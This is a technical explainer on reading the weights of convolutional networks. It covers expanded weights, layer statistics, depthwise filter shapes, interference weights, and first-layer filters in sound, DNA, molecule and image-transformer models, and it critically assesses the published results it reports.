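With L = 5 and R = 1, A is 4, B is 0 and the output is 4. But the expanded weight from L to the output is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and the same holds for R. The expanded weights therefore suggest that texture has no effect on the output, even though the output responds only to texture. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in the real network, where a channel two layers back strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors but seems to have no influence on the boundary detector they feed.

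Keeping the ReLUs and calculating the gradient for a particular input solves the problem. When L = 5 and R = 1, the gradient is 1 for L and −1 for R, and swapping the two values swaps the signs. But the inspector now has to choose inputs, and can no longer describe the unit from its weights alone.

Expanded weights across several layers usually have smooth shapes that remind Voss and colleagues of electron orbitals, though they don't know how to interpret these shapes. Some smoothness is expected because each expanded weight adds up many routes through the network, as the bell-shaped effective receptive field does.

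### Scores for whole layers

Statistics can describe layers that are too large to inspect by eye. Gavrikov and Keuper's database contains 1.4 billion filters, each a single 3×3 slice of weights, from 21,436 ordinary convolutional layers. The layers come from models trained for 11 kinds of task on 71 datasets, which range from natural photographs to medical scans and seismic data.

One of the two scores for each layer is sparsity, the share of slices in which all nine weights are close to zero. If this is true of 256 of the 2,048 slices in the digit classifier's second layer, that layer's sparsity is 0.125.

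Entropy measures the variety of patterns. A principal component analysis of the layer's slices gives nine components, each with a share a of the total variation, and the score is

H = −Σ aᵢ × log₁₀ aᵢ, summed over the nine components

| Slices in the layer | Shares of the variation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All versions of one pattern | 1, then eight zeros | 0 |
| Two patterns in equal measure | 0.5, 0.5, then seven zeros | 0.30 |
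| No preferred pattern | 1/9 each | 0.95 |

Independent random weights have no preferred pattern, so a very high entropy suggests that a layer is untrained. In a small layer, chance alone makes some components look stronger than others. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore generated random layers of various sizes and fitted a threshold to the lowest entropies they got:

T(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 × (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

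where n is the number of slices. The threshold is 0.85 for the digit classifier's first layer, with 32 slices, and 0.95 for its second, with 2,048. A layer above its threshold counts as random. The score is only meaningful if a layer has many more than nine slices.

Over all layers in the database, the average entropy was 0.69, and it fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. The average sparsity was 0.12, but nearly a tenth of the layers had a sparsity above 0.5, so published models often contain many nearly empty slices. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this mostly to networks that are too large for their task. When they trained large networks on CIFAR-10, the deep layers became sparse and their entropy fell close to 0, meaning most slices were copies of one pattern at different strengths.

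The database also includes models from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to adversarial examples. Compared with ordinary ImageNet models, these robust networks had almost no empty slices in their deeper layers, and their entropy was higher at every depth. But adversarial training can make first-layer filters less varied or leave most of them empty, so someone who looked only at that layer might wrongly conclude that robust networks use fewer patterns.

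Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a good model should have almost no sparse slices and entropy that is high but below the random threshold. These criteria are reasonable for finding layers to examine more closely, but they are weaker as a quality score because the robust models also differ from the others in how they were trained. Sparsity also depends on the scale of the weights, so rescaling a channel, as in the two-channel example, can move slices across the sparsity limit without changing what the network does.

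### Similar statistics for different tasks

To compare two groups of models, Gavrikov and Keuper scale every slice by its own largest weight and describe it by how much of each of the nine components it contains. They then compare the distributions P and Q of these amounts in the two groups:

D = Σ aᵢ × KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ), summed over the nine components

KL is the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical. Components that explain more of the variation get more weight.

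Models for classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel) and object detection had similar filter distributions, and so did most models trained on different kinds of images. ResNet-9 networks trained from different random starts had almost identical distributions, with D below 0.00053. Classification models differed most from one another in their first and last layers. Gavrikov and Keuper think the overall similarity supports the common practice of training on ImageNet first, even for a very different application. They argue that the amount and variety of the training data matter more than its subject.

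These results call for caution. More than half of the models (355 of 647) are ImageNet classifiers. As the researchers point out, models for other tasks often contain a classification network as their main part, so some of the similarity comes from that network. Some groups are also very small, with only one model for plants.

A more basic limit is that none of these scores depends on which channels each slice connects. Shuffling the 2,048 slices in the digit classifier's second layer would not change its sparsity, its entropy or the distributions in D, but the classifier would almost certainly stop working. Two networks with the same statistics can therefore compute completely different things.

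The clearest exceptions were discriminators from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains a generator to make fake images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The discriminators' slices were close to random by the entropy test, even though the training had succeeded. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a good generator leaves the discriminator unable to tell the two apart by the end of training. An inspector who treated high entropy as proof of a lack of training would wrongly reject these models.

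### Depthwise filters

Some modern networks have deep filters that are easy to plot. In a depthwise convolution, each filter reads a single input channel, so it can be drawn as one greyscale picture at any depth. A 1×1 convolution then combines the channels. For 96 channels in and out and 7×7 filters, an ordinary convolution needs 49 × 96 × 96 = 451,584 weights, while the depthwise and 1×1 convolutions together need 49 × 96 + 96 × 96 = 13,920. MobileNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt all use this design.

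Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, found that the same few shapes recur throughout such networks, from the first depthwise layer to the last. Most resemble a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, or its derivatives. Here are the middle rows of three 7×7 filters of these general kinds:

```
blur                 0.01   0.14   0.61   1.00   0.61   0.14   0.01
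centre and surround -0.09  -0.02   0.51   1.00   0.51  -0.02  -0.09
edge                -0.03  -0.27  -0.61   0      0.61   0.27   0.03
```

The blur is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. Subtracting a wider Gaussian, here with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, makes the surround negative, so the filter responds to spots. The edge filter is the blur's slope with the sign reversed.

To sort the filters, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each filter into a single number between 0 and 1 and then tries to rebuild the filter from that number. They used more than a million filters of each size. Decoding the numbers from 0 to 1 produces a continuous spectrum of shapes, whose sections the researchers labelled by eye. A 7×7 filter counts as clustered if its similarity to some shape in the spectrum is above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

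| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Filters clustered |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

Random 7×7 filters would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so the recurring shapes are real. But 0.7 is a loose threshold, because at that similarity the shape accounts for only 0.7² = 49% of the filter's squared variation. The other half of a "clustered" filter's variation may be something else.

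The researchers also report that more accurate models generally had more clusterable filters, but this trend depends heavily on ConvMixer. Across the ten models in their main table, the correlation between accuracy and the clustered share is 0.50, and it falls to 0.07 without ConvMixer. ConvNeXt V2 Huge is more accurate than ConvNeXt V2 Tiny but has fewer clustered filters.

The researchers don't know why crosses become more common towards the end of ConvNeXt V2, where they make up most of the recognised shapes in the last depthwise layer. Off-centre squares, also unexplained, appear mainly in one layer of EfficientNet-B4, and two copies trained from different random starts showed a similar pattern. The autoencoder didn't work well for 3×3 filters, so the team used k-means instead. K-means always returns as many groups as the user asks for, so the ten groups it found are weaker evidence.

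These regularities could help an inspector find unusual layers. In HorNet Tiny, hardly any filters in layer 14 match a known shape, although the neighbouring layers and the larger HorNets look normal. Layer 14 is therefore worth a closer look, but the network's accuracy is normal.

Filter size may partly explain why such shapes don't appear in pictures of ordinary convolutions. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in the filters of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which are mostly 3×3 or smaller. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), the slices in every layer of a VGG-11 trained with 7×7 filters looked fairly smooth and repetitive.

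### Are eight shapes enough?

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that depthwise filters converge to sets of general-purpose filters whatever the dataset, task or architecture. The researchers trained a ConvNeXt on ImageNet's man-made objects, froze its depthwise filters and trained the rest of the network on the natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with filters trained on natural objects. Shuffling the filters across layers reduced it only to 86.2%.

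They also exchanged filters between models trained on smaller datasets. Filters learned from 75,000 food photographs classified pictures of cats and dogs 9.5 points more accurately than filters learned from the 4,000 pet photographs. Using the pet filters in the food classifier lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points. So the size of the dataset mattered more than its subject.

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then tried to find the smallest sufficient set. They took 50 shapes from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced each filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the best approximation of the form

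a × shape + b

choosing a and b separately for every filter. Next, they repeatedly removed the shape whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight shapes were left. A second search among close variants of the best ones produced the final eight. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after replacing all depthwise filters, without any retraining:

| | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Small |
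|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise filters | 6,624 | 49,632 | 17,232 |
| Original filters | 83.0% | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| 50 evenly spaced shapes | 75.4% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| 10 evenly spaced shapes | 1.0% | 2.0% | 70.5% |
| 8 selected shapes | 76.7% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
| 8 random shapes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The results for Huge and HorNet are more impressive because the search used only the Tiny network. The count of eight filters is slightly low, since adding b to all 49 weights is the same as adding a flat averaging filter. That makes nine shapes, mixed in different proportions for each filter.

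The eight random shapes are also a weak comparison, because the other weights had adapted to the original filters. A fairer test is to train the rest of the network around fixed random filters, as Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) did in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*. With thousands of different random filters, accuracy was close to normal, but it fell a lot when every channel had to share the same nine filters. The choice of shapes therefore seems to matter mainly when there are only a few of them.

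In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the eight learned shapes with mathematical formulas. Four are small edge filters about half a pixel off-centre, two are wider edge filters that are centred, one sharpens, and one blurs. Of the 6,624 filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 4,176 (63%) are closest to the blur.

Without retraining, the best set of formulas gave an accuracy of 65.7%, which is 11 points less than the eight learned shapes. After 300 passes of training with the filters frozen, the gap almost disappeared. These are averages over three runs:

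| Depthwise filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All learned | 82.79% |
| Eight learned shapes, frozen | 82.70% |
| Eight formulas, frozen | 82.55% |
| Eight formulas with adjustable widths | 82.61% |

To set up the frozen networks, the researchers matched each filter in a fully trained network to whichever of the eight shapes it most resembled, then used the same assignment in the new network. The other weights also came from earlier training. The experiment therefore shows that simple formulas can replace the learned filters with a loss of about a quarter of a point, but not that a network could do without learned filters from the beginning.

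The overall size of a filter's weights is unimportant because other weights can make up for it, but their base level matters. Adding a constant to every weight adds a blurred copy of the channel to the output. Lindeberg and colleagues treat both as unimportant and suggest a bias to compensate for the base level, but a bias can't cancel the blurred copy, which changes with the image.

Even a recognisable depthwise filter explains only a small part of the computation. The 6,624 depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny contain 324,576 weights, about 1.2% of its 28 million parameters. Most of the rest are in the 1×1 convolutions, which determine what each channel represents. An edge filter on channel 200 finds edges in whatever that channel represents, and the filter's picture doesn't show what that is.

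### Large weights that do nothing useful

The methods described so far in this section assume that a large weight between two well-understood units serves a purpose. Recent work on interference weights gives reason to doubt this because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels, so the features have to overlap.

Three features in two channels are enough to show the effect. If their directions are 120 degrees apart and the network only has to copy each feature to its own output, the combined weights from features to outputs are

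```
 1.0  -0.5  -0.5
-0.5   1.0  -0.5
-0.5  -0.5   1.0
```

If only the first feature is present, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into the correct 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, the outputs after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features come out half as large as they should be. The −0.5s are a side effect of the lack of space and make the result worse, but someone reading the table would think the network had learned to make the features suppress each other.

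*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies larger versions of this, for example with 100 features in 20 dimensions. One of its definitions counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the error. When the researchers trained two copies of a toy model from different random starts, only the useful weights matched. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. The researchers call the work very preliminary.

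In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a network trained on real text. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million direct connections between words or word fragments, learned features, positions and outputs. For the fragment "IN", the strongest connection to the output raises the model's prediction of "utions" as the next fragment. That connection can only do harm, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

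Some large weights made sense. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones predicted parts of Chinese characters. To separate meaningful weights from misleading ones, Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions, using about 537 million tokens (words or fragments) of text. Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest effect barely increased the model's error, while removing the 70% with the smallest weights increased it more. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but a random sample suggested that almost half of all connections help at least slightly, which is too many to read one by one.

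Both studies deal with toy and language models, so they don't show how common interference weights are in convolutional networks. However, the expanded weights in *Visualizing Weights* are the same kind of product. Interference would be most likely across bottleneck layers, where the article finds expanded weights most useful, because many channels have to share a few channels in between.

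## Reading first-layer filters in sound, DNA and molecule models and in image transformers

Filters beyond the first layer are hard to read largely because their input channels have no fixed meaning. First-layer filters don't have this problem in any kind of network, but showing them as small pictures works well only if the input is an image. For other data, the inspector has to draw the weights in a way that reflects what the input represents.

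For example, the software package meegnet classifies brain recordings from 102 sensor positions around the head, and its first layer has a weight for each position. meegnet's *Filter Visualisation tutorial* projects these weights onto a map of the scalp, which shows which regions the layer uses. A strip of grey squares in stored order would not show this. However, the tutorial's code averages all the filters before drawing the map, so two filters with opposite patterns would cancel out. Drawing one map per filter would avoid this.

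### Sound waves

A sound recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second for speech. A filter applied directly to this list is a short list of weights. Few people could tell from a plot of the weights which pitch the filter responds to, so the natural choice is to plot its frequency response instead.

Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, trained speech recognisers on 960 hours of audiobooks. The first layer of their best design has 128 filters, each 256 samples (16 milliseconds) long. These filters started out random and became band-pass filters, which let through a limited range of frequencies and block the rest. Together they resembled a Gammatone filterbank, a set of filters that imitates how the inner ear splits sound into frequency bands. A Gammatone filter usually has the form

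g(t) = t³ × e^(−2πbt) × cos(2πft)

where t is time, f is the frequency at the centre of the band and b sets the band's width. It is a tone that swells quickly and fades slowly, much like a Gabor filter with a lopsided envelope. The bands get wider towards high frequencies. By a standard formula for human hearing, the band around 100 Hz is about 35 Hz wide, and the one around 4,000 Hz about 460 Hz.

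The error rates don't support treating a filter's resemblance to the ear as a sign of quality. On the harder of two test sets, the recogniser got 5.9% of words wrong with a fixed Gammatone filterbank, with filters learned from a random start, and with a plain Fourier transform, whose bands are all equally wide. A conventional hand-designed method did slightly better, at 5.6%.

The order of the filters was more surprising. Vieting and colleagues plotted the frequency responses twice, once sorted by peak frequency and once in stored order. In stored order, neighbouring filters formed runs of rising or falling frequency, whereas in two other designs the order looked random. The runs probably form because the next layers have 3×3 filters that slide over time and over the list of first-layer filters. Such a filter can combine two frequency bands only if they are close together in the list. In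 the digit classifier, every second-layer filter takes all the channels as input, so the channel order is arbitrary.

### A cough classifier with plain-coloured filters

Many sound models instead take a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing energy. Their filters look like those of a photograph model but are interpreted differently. When time runs from left to right, a filter for vertical edges detects a sound that suddenly starts or stops, and a filter for horizontal stripes detects steady tones.

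Henna and Lopez Alcaraz (2022), in *From Interpretable Filters to Predictions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise Covid-19 from spectrograms of coughs. They stretched, shifted and added noise to 40 recordings to get 2,760. The first layer has 16 filters of 3×3, and they could see no pattern in that layer beyond single colours.

That may be because they computed feature visualisations, after removing the ReLU, instead of plotting the weights. If the software maximised the average of the whole feature map, a common choice, a first-layer filter could produce almost nothing but a plain colour. As the filter slides across the image, each of its nine positions covers every pixel away from the border once. Brightening any of these pixels in one colour channel therefore changes the feature map's total by the same amount, the sum of the filter's nine weights for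 that channel. This sum is zero for the edge filter from the worked example, so the method could not reveal the edge.

Even the colours in a picture of a filter may be meaningless. Henna and Lopez Alcaraz describe spectrograms that use black for high energy and white for low, and that enter the network as red, green and blue channels. If the three input channels are identical, their weights get identical gradients, so any difference between the weights comes from their random initialisation. It is better to add up the filter's three channels and plot the sum in grey.

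### How a filter becomes a DNA motif

DNA models provide a much better test, because researchers can plant the right answer in the data. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. The network receives it as four rows of numbers, one row per letter. Each position in the sequence has a 1 in the row for its letter and a 0 in the other three, so a filter 19 letters long has 4 × 19 = 76 weights.

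Many of these models predict where transcription factors attach. These are proteins that switch genes on or off, and each prefers a short pattern of letters called a motif. Biologists draw motifs as sequence logos, in which the height of the stack of letters at each position shows how much the position matters:

height = 2 + Σ p(n) × log₂ p(n), summed over the four letters n

where p(n) is the share of binding sites with letter n at that position. If the letter is always G, the height is 2. If it is A half the time and G the other half, the height is 1, and if all four letters are equally common, it is 0.

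There are two ways to turn a filter into a logo. One is to run the filter over many sequences, collect the stretches that activate it most, and count the letters at each position. *FUN-PROSE*, a model of gene activity in fungi, does this with the top 0.5% of activations for each of its 256 filters. The weakness is that the logo can include letters that often occur next to the pattern, even if the filter gives them no weight.

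The other way uses only the weights. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* converts each column of four weights into probabilities with an operation similar to softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each weight and divides each result by the column's total. This suits DNA because only the differences within a column matter. Exactly one of the four letters is present at each position, so a column of (3, 1, 1, 1) gives the same output as (2, 0, 0, 0) with the bias raised by 1. A plot of the raw weights would show two different filters, while softmax gives 71% for A and 10% for each other letter in both cases.

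### Koo and Eddy's test against known motifs

In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, chosen from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. The network's task was to predict which of the 12 factors' motifs were present. Its first layer has 30 filters that each span 19 letters, and its second has 128 filters of length 5. Max pooling follows each of these layers, and two fully connected layers come last.

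The main experiment varied only the sizes of the two pooling windows, which always multiplied to 100 so that the fully connected layers received the same number of inputs. Koo and Eddy then used a standard matching program to compare each filter's logo with JASPAR, a public database of motifs. The results are averages over five training runs. The accuracy score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing.

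| First pooling window | Accuracy score | Filters matching any motif in JASPAR | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The networks are about equally accurate, but their first layers are very different. Nearly every filter shows a planted motif with a pooling window of 25, while only one of the 150 filters from the five runs does without pooling.

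Koo and Eddy explain this with an example in which one first-layer filter detects the fragment CAC and another detects GTG. With little pooling, the second layer still receives roughly where each fragment was, so it can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. With a pooling window of 20 letters, it receives only the information that both fragments occurred somewhere in the window, so it can't distinguish the two motifs. The first layer then has to detect whole motifs, because no later layer can assemble them. When a later layer can assemble motifs from fragments, training does little to extend the fragments because the error is already low.

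Several further networks test this explanation:

| First pooling window | Other settings | Accuracy score | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, moved 2 letters at a time | | 0.921 | 89.3% |
| 2 | Second-layer filters of length 1 | 0.969 | 74.7% |
| 4 | First-layer filters of 9 letters | 0.954 | 3.3% |
| 25 | First-layer filters of 9 letters | 0.958 | 98.0% |
| 2 | First-layer filters of 3 letters | 0.968 | 0% |
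| 50 | First-layer filters of 3 letters | 0.648 | 0% |

The network in the first row has feature maps as long as those of the network with an ordinary window of 2, and the same number of parameters. Its filters still match, so the blurring of positions matters, not the size of the map. The network in the second row has a small pooling window and the usual first layer, but its second-layer filters have length 1 and can't join neighbouring fragments, and the share of matching filters rises from 0.7% to 74.7%. The last two rows show that three-letter fragments are enough for good predictions if later layers can put them together, but are nearly useless otherwise.

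The missing motifs appear in later layers. In the network without pooling after its first layer, 84.7% of the second-layer filters match a planted motif. When Koo and Eddy inserted another convolutional layer before any pooling, the shares of matching filters in the first, second and third layers were 0%, 0.6% and 89.1%.

A filter can count as a match when it captures only a large part of a motif. Filters of nine letters match 98% of the time, although some of the planted motifs are longer. Without pooling, 36 of the 150 filters matched a motif in the JASPAR database, but 35 of those motifs were not in the data. Anyone who checks filters only against a database, as many genomics papers do, could easily report a motif that the data doesn't contain.

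The true motifs are less certain in real DNA, so Koo and Eddy counted how many filters matched known motifs of the 12 proteins in their data. The share of matching filters rose from 2% without pooling to about 75% with windows of 10 or 25. On this data, the networks with readable filters were slightly less accurate. The area under the precision-recall curve, which also has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.626 without pooling to 0.580 with a window of 25. Increasing the number of first-layer filters from 30 to 120 raised the latter score to 0.637, though the network without pooling might also have improved with more filters.

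The first layer of a DNA model can learn whole motifs or only fragments of them from the same training data, depending on the layers that follow, so fragmentary filters are not a sign of poor training. The layer table shows which to expect, because it lists the pooling window and the parameter count, from which the reader can work out the second layer's filter length. Readable filters also don't show how much the network relies on each motif. Koo and Eddy found that the number of filters devoted to a motif probably reflects how easy it is to find from a random initialization.

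### Changing the activation function

Large pooling windows restrict the design of the rest of the network. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) avoids this restriction by replacing the first layer's ReLU with the exponential function. Suppose a filter gives 6 for a full motif and 3 for half of one. The full motif counts twice as much after a ReLU, but about 20 times as much after the exponential, which turns the values into about 403 and 20. Background noise that gets through is also greatly amplified, and later layers have trouble removing it, so the first layer has to respond strongly to whole motifs and hardly at all to anything else.

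On the synthetic sequences, about 94% of the filters matched a planted motif even in a network with a pooling window of 2. In a deeper network trained on real DNA, 58% of the filters matched a relevant motif, compared with 1% when the same network used a ReLU, although the two versions predicted about equally well. A ReLU with a slope of 400 didn't help, so large outputs alone are not enough to make filters match motifs.

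Later designs use both ideas. *ExplaiNN* has many small units, each with a single filter of 19 letters and an exponential activation. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* tests a shallow network with a pooling window of 50 and a deeper one, each with both activation functions. One model in *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics* has 256 filters of 19 letters, a length chosen to capture full motifs. According to Koo and Eddy's results, that length alone would not be enough, but the model also has no second convolutional layer to assemble fragments.

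### Molecules

In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring*, Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues (2018) inspected a network that scores how well a small molecule, such as a drug candidate, fits into a protein. The input is a three-dimensional grid with 35 channels, one for each type of atom (16 types in the protein and 19 in the small molecule). The first layer has 32 filters of 3×3×3, so each has 35 × 27 = 945 weights, and no single picture can show them.

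Hochuli and colleagues made two plots. The first shows each filter's average weight for each atom type. Metals and some other rare atoms have low averages in all filters, which the researchers take as a sign that the network isn't overfitting to rare cases. They suggest merging these types into one. But a channel that is almost always empty produces almost no gradient, so its weights would stay small even if the metal mattered a great deal in the few proteins that contain it. An average can also be near zero because positive and negative weights cancel.

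Nine of the 32 filters have mostly negative weights and a negative bias, and the researchers suspect that these filters became inactive during training. This is plausible because atom densities are never negative, so a filter with only negative weights and a negative bias would never activate. However, these nine have some positive weights, so confirming that they are inactive requires running molecules through the network.

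The second plot shows all the weights, with the 27 for each atom type laid out in a line. Several atom types that form hydrogen bonds have bands of alternating positive and negative weights. These bands are easy to overinterpret. If the weights rise from −1 through 0 to 1 along one direction of the 3×3×3 cube, the line can repeat −1, 0, 1 nine times, which looks like fine stripes. Three 3×3 squares side by side would show the gradient. There is no catalogue of correct chemical filters to compare these with. Hochuli and colleagues also point out that the filters can't explain the score of any particular molecule.

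### Patch embeddings in image transformers

Image transformers also begin with filters that an inspector can plot. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers by computing weighted sums of its pixels. This step, called patch embedding, is a convolution whose filter size and stride both equal the patch size (*Dive into Deep Learning*). The base model with 16×16 patches has 768 filters with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 weights each. Including biases, they have 590,592 parameters, or 0.7% of the model's total.

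The earlier rule about aliasing doesn't carry over, because 768 filters can record all 768 numbers in a patch, and later layers can combine the filters' outputs to recover the fine detail. Under that rule, with a stride of 16, stripes would have to be more than 32 pixels apart to avoid aliasing, and no filter of this size could show two of them.

The best-known picture of these filters, from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, shows the main principal components of the 1,024 filters in a larger model with 32×32 patches, not the individual filters. These components look like smooth waves and blobs of various widths. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) prints 28 of them beside AlexNet's 96 filters and observes that the transformer's patterns spread over more of the patch. The survey links this to the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image. The comparison is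 unfair because the principal components of many small edge filters at different positions would also be broad waves.

Plotting the components is still useful because the individual filters need not mean anything. The embedding has no ReLU after it, and the layers that follow begin by computing weighted sums of its outputs, so they can undo almost any rotation-like mixing of the filters. Such mixing does not change the components if they are calculated without subtracting the average filter.

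Filters vary even among related networks with the same kind of first layer. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network that replaces the transformer's attention step with fully connected layers. With 32×32 patches, its filters are coarse and Gabor-like at every model size. With 16×16 patches, most have fine detail and no clear structure. Compression could explain the difference. A 32×32 patch has 3,072 numbers, more than the layer has outputs, so some information must be lost, and coarse filters would preserve most of the variation in photographs. A 16×16 patch has few enough numbers for the layer to keep all of its information.

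ConvMixer doesn't fit this explanation. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows Gabor-like filters and blobs of colour for both 14×14 and 7×7 pixel patches, although a 7×7 patch has only 147 numbers and the layer has 768 outputs. One difference is that ConvMixer applies an activation function directly after the patch embedding, so later layers can't freely unmix the filters. Some of its filters look like noise. The researchers think more regularisation, training or data may be needed, but they warn against reading much into the pictures.

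Restricting the form of the filters doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Quick ViTs* (2025) tests a transformer whose patch filters must follow a fixed scheme of rotations and reflections. The transformer reached 83.0% on ImageNet, compared with 82.4% for the same design with unrestricted patch filters.

Some recent image generators compress the patch much more. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) discusses an image-denoising model that squeezes the 12,288 numbers in each 64×64-pixel patch through a bottleneck of only 128 before expanding them again. The paper argues that this limit encourages the embedding to discard directions that contain mostly noise. As with random filters that 1×1 convolutions combine, it is best to plot the product of the two sets of weights. Every resulting filter is a mixture of the same 128 patterns.
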